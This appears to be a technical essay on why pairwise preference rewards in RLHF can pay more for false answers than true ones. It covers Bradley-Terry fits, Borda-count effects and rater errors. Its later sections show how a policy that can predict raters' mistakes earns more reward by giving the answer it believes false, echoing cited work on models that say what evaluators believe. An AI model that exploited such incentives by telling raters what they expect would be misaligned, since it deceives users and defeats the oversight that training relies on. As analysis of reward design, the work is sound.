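# Why pairwise preference rewards do not make truthful answers the best-paid ones

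## Preference rewards, scoring rules and the test of incentive compatibility

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about their answers. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers turn many of these choices into a numerical reward and train the model to write answers that earn a higher reward. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT when it released the model in 2022, and developers of leading chat models have used some version of the method since.

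Comparisons are attractive because they work where nobody can write down what a good answer is. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Readers can say which poem they like better, though there is no answer key. Developers also use preference rewards for questions that have a correct answer, such as who is president of the United States, and there too the rater only says which answer is better. Whether the correct answer earns the highest reward therefore depends on the rater. Economists call a payment incentive compatible if it encourages people to report what they actually believe, and the idea carries over to a training reward with little change.

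### From a choice to a reward

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it responds to questions. Next they collect comparisons between answers (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) and fit a reward model to them, a network that gives each answer to a question a single score. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score highly (InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts). In this last stage the language model is called the policy, meaning the part of the system that chooses the answer.

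An assumption about raters links their choices to the scores. Take a fixed question and two answers, A and B, with scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Read backwards, the formula makes the gap between two scores equal to the log-odds of the preference, that is, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. If raters pick A over B four times in five, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is log 4, about 1.39. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so a score means something only next to the score of another answer to the same question.

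The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Developers adjust it to minimise, on average over all the recorded comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. If it scores the chosen answer higher by 1.39, the loss falls to 0.22, and if it scores the rejected answer higher by the same amount, the loss rises to 1.61. With enough comparisons, and if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the fitted gap converges to the log-odds of raters choosing one answer over the other. The formula has no term for correctness, and the only label in the data is which answer the rater chose, so any information about the facts has to enter through that choice.

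### Training the policy on the score

Maximising the score alone would be risky. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and that an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the starting model. The objective is

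maximise E(r(y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, and the number β sets how heavily it counts.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

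where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Put both terms of the objective under one average, divide by −β, and the task becomes minimising the average of log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))). Dividing the lower expression by Z turns it into a proper probability distribution, at the price of a constant, log Z, that the policy cannot affect. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is that distribution.

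Dividing the solution for A by the solution for B removes Z and shows what training does to a pair of answers:

π_best(A) / π_best(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose again that raters prefer A four times in five. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 4. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million. A moderate preference among raters can thus become near-certainty in the policy. The penalty also limits how far a rare answer can rise, and an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability. But for every positive β, the odds move towards the higher-scoring answer. A stronger penalty makes this shift smaller but doesn't reverse it, so the reward deserves to be studied separately from the rest of the training set-up.

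Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the same Bradley-Terry model without a separate reward network by using β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the score. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and apply the reward when a question comes in. The system then draws N candidate answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger N selects more strongly for high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses both this option and the penalised objective.

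RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, trains on about a million preference pairs and then on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, finishes its training with a stage that combines verifiable rewards and preference reward models. Preference rewards are therefore used mainly for questions that no program can check, including many questions of fact.

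### Paying for a reported belief

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules that give people a reason to reveal private information. Its best-known example is the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, so she does best by bidding what the object is worth to her.

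The same idea applies to forecasts. Let someone believe that an event will happen with probability p, and let her report a probability q. Once the outcome X is known (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), she receives a payment R(q, X). The payment is incentive compatible if, for every belief p and every report q,

E_p(R(p, X)) ≥ E_p(R(q, X)),

where E_p is the expected value according to her own belief. Both occurrences of "every" matter. A payment that rewards loud certainty suits a forecaster who happens to be certain, and it fails because it tempts everyone else to exaggerate. The inequality also has a loophole, since a flat fee for any report satisfies it. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, therefore work with the strict version, under which the true belief must earn more than any different report.

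A payment R that meets the condition is a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if it meets the strict version. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to reward honest forecasts and compare forecasters. The most familiar is the quadratic score,

R(q, X) = 1 − (q − X)².

For a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, four possible reports work out as follows.

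| Reported probability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Claiming certainty earns a perfect score 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.70, while the honest report averages 0.79. In general, reporting q when the belief is p earns an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when q equals p. For p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.79 − (q − 0.7)².

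Rules that look just as sensible can reward misreporting. If the payment is 1 minus the distance between report and outcome, without squaring it, the forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.58 if she reports 0.7 and 0.70 if she reports 1. Anyone whose belief is above one half maximizes their expected payment by reporting 1.

Rewarding forecasters by rank can give them a reason to misreport even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, who compete for a single prize that goes to the higher score. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has a 0.8 chance. Forecasters play for rank in real contests too. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college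 basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and had searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no single-prize contest is strictly incentive compatible if it picks its winner without randomness.

A pairwise comparison resembles a forecasting contest in that an answer wins by beating a rival. It differs in a more basic way from both forecasting contests and scoring rules, which score forecasts against the outcome. In a comparison, a rater picks the winner and may never learn the outcome.

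### Truthful answers and honest answers

Most answers from a language model assert something without giving a probability. Such an assertion can match the model's beliefs but not the facts, or the reverse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it names the value to which the model assigns the highest probability given what it has observed.

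Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen for offside calls. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they err and the referee repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct call. He too is honest but not truthful, this time because his own belief is wrong. Conversely, a referee who says the opposite of what he thinks is dishonest but will sometimes be truthful by accident.

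A reward can only encourage a model to be honest, because the model cannot report facts it has no way of knowing. Rewarding true answers is one way to encourage honesty. Suppose a model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward for each answer is the probability that it is correct, so "sunny" has an expected reward of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Friedl and colleagues make the same argument about a referee whose calls are checked by an infallible video review after the match. He should always say what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

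Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the answer that earns the most reward is the one the evaluator will judge correct, whatever the model believes. Unpredictable mistakes may preserve the incentive to answer truthfully. However, their evaluator marks one answer at a time as right or wrong, so the result does not establish what happens when a rater compares two answers.

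All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs, which philosophers dispute, but the tests here need only a set of probabilities that describes how the model weighs the possible answers. Even these probabilities can be hard to observe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot.

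Behaviour is a rougher guide to what a model believes, but at least one experiment suggests that it is informative. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes models to report, when asked in a second turn, whether their previous answer was true, and tests whether this honesty carries over to other situations. The experiment used hard exam questions that a model had answered wrongly in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, and treated that answer as the model's belief. The carry-over mostly disappeared when the reports in training matched the facts but contradicted the belief, and a substantial part of it returned when they matched the belief but contradicted the facts. A repeated answer is only a proxy for belief, but if only the facts mattered, the results should have been the reverse.

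### Testing the policy's incentives

The incentives at issue are the policy's, because the policy holds the information and chooses the answer on which the reward depends. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) is a recent precedent, which aims to train a language model to behave as a strategic agent whose truthful report maximises its score. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) belong to a separate literature on raters who misreport their own preferences to steer the trained model.

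We can treat the policy as a strategic reporter without assuming that it wants anything, because training makes answers with higher reward more likely. Across all the questions on which a model has good grounds for 70% confidence in "yes", "yes" will be correct about 70% of the time. Training reinforces the way of answering that gets the highest average reward over these questions, and that average is the expected reward at a belief of 0.7.

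Friedl and colleagues point out a difference from economics, though. An auctioneer faces a bidder whose wants are already fixed and has to hand over the object, whereas training shapes the model itself, and afterwards people ask it questions without rewarding it. Friedl and colleagues prove that even feedback that is always correct during training cannot guarantee an honest model, because a model that says what the evaluator would believe gets the same reward until it meets a question on which the evaluator would be wrong. Passing an incentive test therefore doesn't prove that the trained model will be honest, but failing one means that training pushes away from honesty from the start.

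For a preference reward the test runs as follows. Let b stand for the policy's belief, the probabilities it gives to the possible correct answers, and let h(b) be the honest answer under that belief: the most probable answer if the policy asserts one, or the probability itself if it states one. The reward passes if, for every belief b and every answer a that the policy could give instead,

E_b(reward for h(b)) ≥ E_b(reward for a),

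and it passes strictly if the honest answer earns more than every dishonest one. The average covers both what turns out to be correct and what the rater chooses.

Testing for incentive compatibility requires three pieces of information. The first is what the policy believes, including anything it can predict about the rater. The second is what the rater knows when choosing, because the facts can affect the reward only through the rater's choice. The third is how the developer converts choices into reward. A developer might reward an answer with its win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer it to other answers, or with its fitted Bradley-Terry score, which puts the same preferences on a log-odds scale. Two answers can rank one way on average win rate and the other way on average log-odds, so the same choices by the same raters can favor different answers depending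 on which method the developer uses.

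## Working out which answer a preference reward pays for

If you know how raters choose, you can work out in four steps which bare answer (one without a stated probability) gets the highest preference reward.

1. List the answers that the policy could give to the question.
2. For each pair of answers, write down the share of raters who prefer one to the other.
3. Convert the shares into scores. With two answers, the gap between the scores is the log-odds of the share. With three or more, the scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit.
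4. Compare the answer with the highest score with the answer that the policy thinks most likely to be correct.

If those two answers differ, the policy loses reward by being honest. Answers that state a probability need a separate calculation.

### Two possible answers

Take a yes-or-no question on which the policy is 90% sure of "yes". Suppose that 30% of raters believe "yes" and 70% believe "no", that each rater picks the answer they believe, and that these shares would be the same whichever answer was correct. "Yes" then wins 30% of its comparisons with "no", so

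r(yes) − r(no) = log(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85.

"No" gets the highest reward. The formula includes the share of raters who believe "yes" but not the policy's own belief, so the gap is the same whether the policy is 51% or 99.9% sure.

An honest policy that believes "no" does well under this reward, but only because it agrees with most raters. An honest policy that believes "yes" always does worse than a dishonest one. Incentive compatibility has to hold for every belief, so the reward fails. Changing the scores would not help. "Yes" must score at least as high as "no" when the policy gives "yes" a probability above one half, and the opposite must hold when the probability is below one half. Only equal scores satisfy both conditions, and they give every answer the same reward.

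With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same policy's expected reward would be 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The policy's belief could also matter under a preference reward if raters' choices varied with the facts or if the policy could not predict their errors, but neither is true in the example.

The weight of the KL penalty, β, determines how far the policy moves. If the starting policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time, its odds of "yes" are 9 to 1, and the optimal trained policy has odds of 9 · exp(−0.85/β).

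| KL penalty weight β | How often the trained optimum says "yes" | The same, with a reward of 1 for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | almost 100% |

At a weight of 1, the policy still outputs "yes" most of the time, but only because of its starting point. If it had started at 50% "yes", it would end at 30%, exactly the raters' split. Below a weight of about 0.39, it outputs "no" more often than "yes", although the training provided no evidence for "no".

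Returning the highest-scoring of N candidate answers has a similar effect. "Yes" is returned only if all N candidates are "Yes", which has a probability of 0.9 to the power N, or 48% with seven candidates and 19% with sixteen.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry model can recover the true difference in value between two answers from raters' choices. Every answer has a true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. Under these assumptions, the 70% share for "no" means that its true value is 0.85 higher, and that the other 30% of raters had biases large enough to outweigh this difference. If most raters share a mistake,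 the difference between their biases is not centred on zero, and the fitted values include the effect of the mistake.

A different statistical model would not fix this. The comparisons come out 30 to 70 whether "yes" or "no" is true, so any method that uses only the comparisons will give the same scores in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

### Three answers and a majority that knows the truth

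When there are two possible answers, the true one gets the highest reward if more than half of the raters know it, but a majority is no longer enough when there are three. Suppose a policy is asked for the capital of Australia and can answer Canberra (A, which is true), Sydney (B) or Melbourne (C). Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C because they know the capital and find Sydney a more understandable mistake than Melbourne. The other 40% rank them B, C, A because they believe the capital is Sydney, would consider Melbourne, and think Canberra is too small.

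| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Canberra | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, Sydney | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, Melbourne | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sydney has the highest average win rate and the highest Bradley-Terry score, even though most raters rank Canberra first and it therefore beats each rival head to head. Every rater prefers Sydney to Melbourne, which raises Sydney's average. Canberra has no unanimous win, because the raters who are wrong about the capital rank it last.

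Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in a real network in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, using the same pattern of rankings with colours in place of cities. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which 60% ranked blue, red, green and 40% ranked red, green, blue. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. The trained model's answer was red almost every time. When they removed green, which nobody had ranked first, and left the rankings of red and blue as they were, the answer was blue almost every time. A favourite colour has no correct value, and the experiment used a single prompt with one-word answers, so it is evidence of how the fit combines preferences, but not of how often raters of factual questions have preferences like these.

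When k possible answers are compared equally often, the true answer is certain to score highest if and only if more than (k − 1)/k of the raters put it first. That threshold is one half with two answers, two thirds with three and 90% with ten. In the worst case, a share m of the raters put the true answer first and the same false answer second, while the rest put that false answer first and the true answer last. The true answer then has an average win rate of m. The false answer beats the true answer among a share 1 − m of the raters and beats every other answer among all of them, so its average win rate is 1 − m/(k − 1). The two averages are equal when m = (k − 1)/k.

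### Why the fit ranks answers by average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general result for what it calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention a grant for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the reward model, which does not receive users' incomes as input, learns to score the grant information low. On a factual question, the hidden context includes what each rater believes. The reward model receives the question and the answer, but not whether the rater was in the 60% or the 40%.

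Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Under these conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its average win rate is higher. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. With five voters split three to two as above, Sydney earns 7 points, Canberra 6 and Melbourne 2.

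The proof that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give is short. Fix a question and consider the score r(y) of one answer. Raising it slightly changes the loss in proportion to the difference between the win rate that the scores predict for y and the win rate that raters actually give it. At the lowest loss this difference must be zero, so for every answer y

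average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y beats z),

where both averages run over the answers z that y could meet. Let z include y itself and count that as half a win, so that every answer faces the same list of opponents. The left side is then one fixed function of the score r(y), and it rises with r(y), because σ does. An answer with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse.

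The equation guarantees that the averages are right, but individual pairs can still be wrong. In the Australian example, the fit gives Canberra a score of 0, Sydney 0.31 and Melbourne −1.24.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra over Sydney | 60% | 42% |
| Canberra over Melbourne | 60% | 78% |
| Sydney over Melbourne | 100% | 82% |

Canberra's two predicted shares average 60% and Sydney's average 70%, as they should. But the fit reverses the comparison between the two, predicting that Sydney is preferred to Canberra. No three scores can reproduce all the actual shares. Canberra's 60% against each rival would put Sydney and Melbourne level with each other, 0.41 below Canberra, while the unanimous preference for Sydney over Melbourne would require an infinite gap between them.

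If the shares did follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a majority for the truth would be enough. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some answer then always beats every other by a majority, and that RLHF selects it. Without that assumption, RLHF can miss such an answer even when it exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct another such case. In it, 60% of raters value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, and the average values follow the same order. The fit still ranks b first, because b wins 90% of its comparisons with c while a wins only 60% of its comparisons with c.

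Training then favors answers in the order of their scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count. With a penalty, training multiplies the probability of the answer with the highest average win rate by the largest factor. Suppose the starting policy says Canberra 90% of the time and the other two cities 5% each. At a penalty weight of 0.1, Sydney's 0.31 lead in score over Canberra is enough to make Sydney the more frequent answer, at 54% to 46%.

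### How the comparisons are collected

The original theorem assumes that developers draw pairs of answers uniformly. In practice, the answers usually come from a language model, which produces some much more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that the result still holds if the average win rate is measured against answers drawn from whatever distribution supplied the comparisons.

This can change which answer gets the highest reward. When the opponent is Canberra or Sydney, Canberra's win rate is 10 points higher than Sydney's (again counting a meeting with itself as half a win). When the opponent is Melbourne, Sydney's is 40 points higher. Sydney therefore scores highest if Melbourne makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and Canberra does below that share. A model that already says Canberra 90% of the time would produce Melbourne too rarely for Sydney to score highest.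 The risk is greater when the starting model is unsure and its samples spread over several wrong answers.

Rewordings matter for the same reason. A language model can express one answer in many ways, and each variant of "Melbourne" in the comparisons is another answer that "Sydney" easily beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a fit that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that near-duplicates have little effect. Its results depend on how the developer measures the similarity of two answers.

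Developers can also collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many do this, and that it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Canberra wins two such contests, Sydney one and Melbourne none, so the true answer now scores highest. The same step makes things worse on the yes-or-no question, because it turns a 70% majority for "no" into a unanimous one, and the fitted gap then grows until something other than the data limits it.

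Asking only one rater about each pair does not solve the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, but the majority is then just that evaluator's choice, which may differ from what most raters prefer. If a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three Australian pairs, Sydney wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time and Canberra wins both of its own 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each city wins once and the three tie.

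Asking raters to choose from longer lists brings a different problem. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) paired short GPT-3.5 answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize with more informative ones from GPT-4. When a large majority of raters preferred the GPT-4 answers, a reward model fitted to these pairs correctly scored those answers higher. When each list instead held one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is probably because raters divide their choices among similar answers, a problem that pairs largely avoid. If 70% of raters like the GPT-4 style and divide evenly among three examples of it, each gets about 23% of the choices, against 30% for the lone GPT-3.5 answer.

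These calculations describe an ideal fit in which every answer has its own score. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, which can introduce further errors. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The four steps therefore give the incentive in the comparisons, but the scores that a particular reward model assigns have to be measured.

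### Do raters have any reason to prefer a false answer?

One might object that this argument overstates the importance of disagreement between raters. Tastes in poetry differ, but on a plain factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, a rater has no reason to weigh anything except which answer is correct.

This largely describes what raters are trying to do, and developers' instructions call for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a rating prompt based on the instructions that Anthropic gave its human raters. It calls for fact-checking and includes the warning "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!" Every rater in the yes-or-no example already follows that instruction by picking the answer they believe is correct, but 70% of them are mistaken about which answer that is.

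Random errors and shared errors have different effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the differences between raters act as independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value to raters. Slips of attention might act as noise of this kind, but a common misconception does not, because it leads many raters to value the same false answer more highly.

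The objection is stronger against the three-answer example, which needs raters to have firm preferences between two answers they both consider wrong. A rater who cares only about correctness has no reason to prefer either. If such raters choose at random instead, the 60% who believe Canberra divide evenly between Sydney and Melbourne, and the 40% who believe Sydney divide evenly between Canberra and Melbourne. Canberra's average win rate then rises to 70% and Sydney's falls to 55%. In general, if raters choose at random whenever they believe neither answer, and developers draw pairs uniformly, the fit ranks answers by how many raters believe each one. The true answer then gets the highest reward whenever more raters believe it than any other answer, even if those raters are a minority.

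Raters choosing between two wrong answers are unlikely to choose at random. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording and order of the options. Raters who must choose can do the same, and if they keep picking the better-written mistake, their choices are not random. In two datasets of human feedback, the researchers found that inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of harm are more open to interpretation than the name of a capital, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The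 finding is therefore most relevant when correctness cannot settle the choice because both answers are wrong or, as with the two replies about Oppenheimer, both are right.

The reversal in the Australian example also requires raters to have quite consistent preferences. Even if everyone who believes the capital is Sydney ranks Canberra last, Sydney comes out ahead only if more than two thirds of those who know the capital prefer Sydney to Melbourne. If half of the believers in Sydney prefer Canberra to Melbourne, Sydney cannot overtake Canberra. A false answer can therefore win when most raters know the truth, but this depends on how they rank the other answers, whereas when most raters are wrong about a yes-or-no question, the false answer always earns the higher reward.

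## What a rater must know for truth to pay best

In the yes-or-no example, 70% of raters chose "no" whichever answer was correct, so the policy's belief had no effect on its reward. Belief affects the reward when raters choose an answer more often if it is correct. Whether an honest answer then earns the highest reward depends on what the raters know and how well the policy can predict their mistakes.

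### The belief at which "yes" starts to pay

Suppose raters pick "yes" with probability a when "yes" is true, and pick "no" with probability b when "no" is true. The policy gives "yes" a probability of p, and its reward is the chance that its answer beats the other one. If it answers "yes", it expects

p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b),

because raters pick a true "yes" with probability a and a false one with probability 1 − b. One of the two answers has to win, so "no" earns one minus this amount, and "yes" pays best when the amount is above one half. For a + b above 1, this happens when

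p > (b − 0.5) / (a + b − 1).

An honest policy switches from "no" to "yes" at a belief of 0.5, and the threshold equals 0.5 only if a equals b. Raters therefore have to be equally accurate about both answers, but they don't have to be very accurate. Raters who are right 55% of the time in either case meet this condition. Raters with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 are more accurate in both cases but don't meet it, because their threshold is 0.20.

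If a policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.25 and these more knowledgeable raters judge its answers, "yes" wins 52.5% of its comparisons and "no" wins 47.5%. The raters are right about two thirds of the time on such questions, yet the reward favors "yes", which is wrong three times in four. This happens because the raters reject "yes" too rarely when "no" is true.

The threshold shifts a little if the reward is a Bradley-Terry score fitted question by question. The score gap is then log(a / (1 − a)) in favour of "yes" when "yes" is true, and log(b / (1 − b)) in favour of "no" when "no" is true. "Yes" pays best when

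p > log(b / (1 − b)) / (log(a / (1 − a)) + log(b / (1 − b))).

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the two logarithms are 2.20 and 0.41, and the threshold is 0.16. This is lower than the earlier 0.20 because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, which gives the 90% majority more weight. If the reward model cannot distinguish the questions where "yes" is true from those where it is false, it fits the pooled share of votes, and the threshold returns to 0.20.

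| Chance of picking a true "yes" (a) | Chance of picking a true "no" (b) | Threshold if the reward is the chance of winning | Threshold if the reward is a Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

If b is below one half but a + b is above 1, "yes" earns the higher expected reward whatever the policy believes. If a + b equals 1, as in the 30/70 example, the votes do not depend on the facts, so there is no threshold. If a + b is below 1, the inequality reverses, and "yes" earns the higher expected reward when the policy's belief in it is low.

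### Raters who know the answer

If raters always recognise the correct answer, a and b are both 1. "Yes" then earns p and "no" earns 1 − p, just as if the developer gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward passes.

With more than two possible answers, whether the truthful answer gets the highest expected reward also depends on how these raters choose between two wrong ones. If there are three possible answers and raters choose at random between wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p + (1 − p)/4, which is highest for the most probable answer. But many raters would sensibly prefer the wrong answer that is closer to the truth.

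Suppose a policy assigns a 40% probability to a bridge having been built in 1930, 25% to 1940 and 35% to 1950. Raters know the date and prefer the answer nearer to it, splitting evenly if two answers are equally near.

| Answer | Policy's belief | Expected win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 40% | 46% |
| 1940 | 25% | 63% |
| 1950 | 35% | 41% |

The least probable answer, 1940, gets the highest reward because it never ranks last. Raters' perfect knowledge is therefore enough to make truthful answers the best rewarded when there are two possible answers, but with three or more, raters must also treat all errors as equally bad. A reader who takes 1940 to be the year with the highest probability under the policy will be misled, although it could be defended as a sensible guess because it is never more than ten years off.

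### Mistakes that the policy cannot predict, and mistakes that it can

Most raters make mistakes. If they are right with the same probability a on both answers, and the policy has no way to tell on which questions they will be wrong, then "yes" expects to win with probability

0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5).

Rater mistakes shrink the advantage of the more probable answer without reversing it, so the reward passes for every a above one half. A policy that is 70% sure wins 70% of its comparisons with perfect raters, but only 54% with raters who are right 60% of the time. Distinguishing a 54% win rate from 50% takes about 30 times as many comparisons as distinguishing a 70% win rate from 50%. The smaller advantage also counts for less against the KL penalty.

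This favourable result depends on the policy not knowing when raters are likely to be wrong. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which touch on a common misconception. Overall they are right 80% of the time. If the policy can't tell the questions apart, a = b = 0.8 and it does best by being honest. If it can recognise the misleading questions, a = b = 0.2 on them, so a + b is below 1 and the expected reward is higher for the answer it thinks less likely to be true.

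If the policy is 90% sure of its answer to every question, the honest answer wins 26% of comparisons on the misleading questions and the opposite answer wins 74%. Over the whole set, a policy that is always honest wins 74% of comparisons, while one that is honest on the ordinary questions and gives the opposite answer on the misleading ones wins 84%.

If the policy assigns probability t to a question being misleading, its estimate of the probability that raters are right is 0.95 − 0.75t. This drops below one half when t exceeds 0.6, so the policy doesn't need to be certain that the question is misleading. A cue that is six times as common in misleading questions as in ordinary ones raises t from 0.2 to 0.6. The question's wording or its resemblance to a well-known myth could supply such a cue, and the reward model can learn it too.

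The reward therefore fails when raters' errors are predictable from the question, as Friedl and colleagues found for an evaluator who marks one answer at a time. The two versions of the example differ only in the policy, so a reward that is incentive compatible for a weak model may not be for a more capable one.

In economics, *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies the same problem in firms that judge workers subjectively. A boss wants to know some quantity, which a worker can measure by putting in effort. The boss never learns the true value but has a noisy estimate, and pays the worker more the closer the worker's report is to that estimate. The worker also has some idea of what the boss's estimate is.

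For example, suppose the worker's measurement is 100 and the worker has a clue that the boss's estimate is 80. All errors are independent and normally distributed. The boss's estimate has three times the error variance of the measurement, and the clue differs from the boss's estimate by an error with the same variance as the measurement's. Using both the measurement and the clue, the worker's best estimate of the quantity is 96, but the best prediction of the boss's estimate is 84, so the worker reports 84. Without the clue, the worker would have reported 100, because the worker's own measurement would have been the best prediction of the boss's estimate. If the clue had revealed the boss's estimate exactly, the worker would have reported 80.

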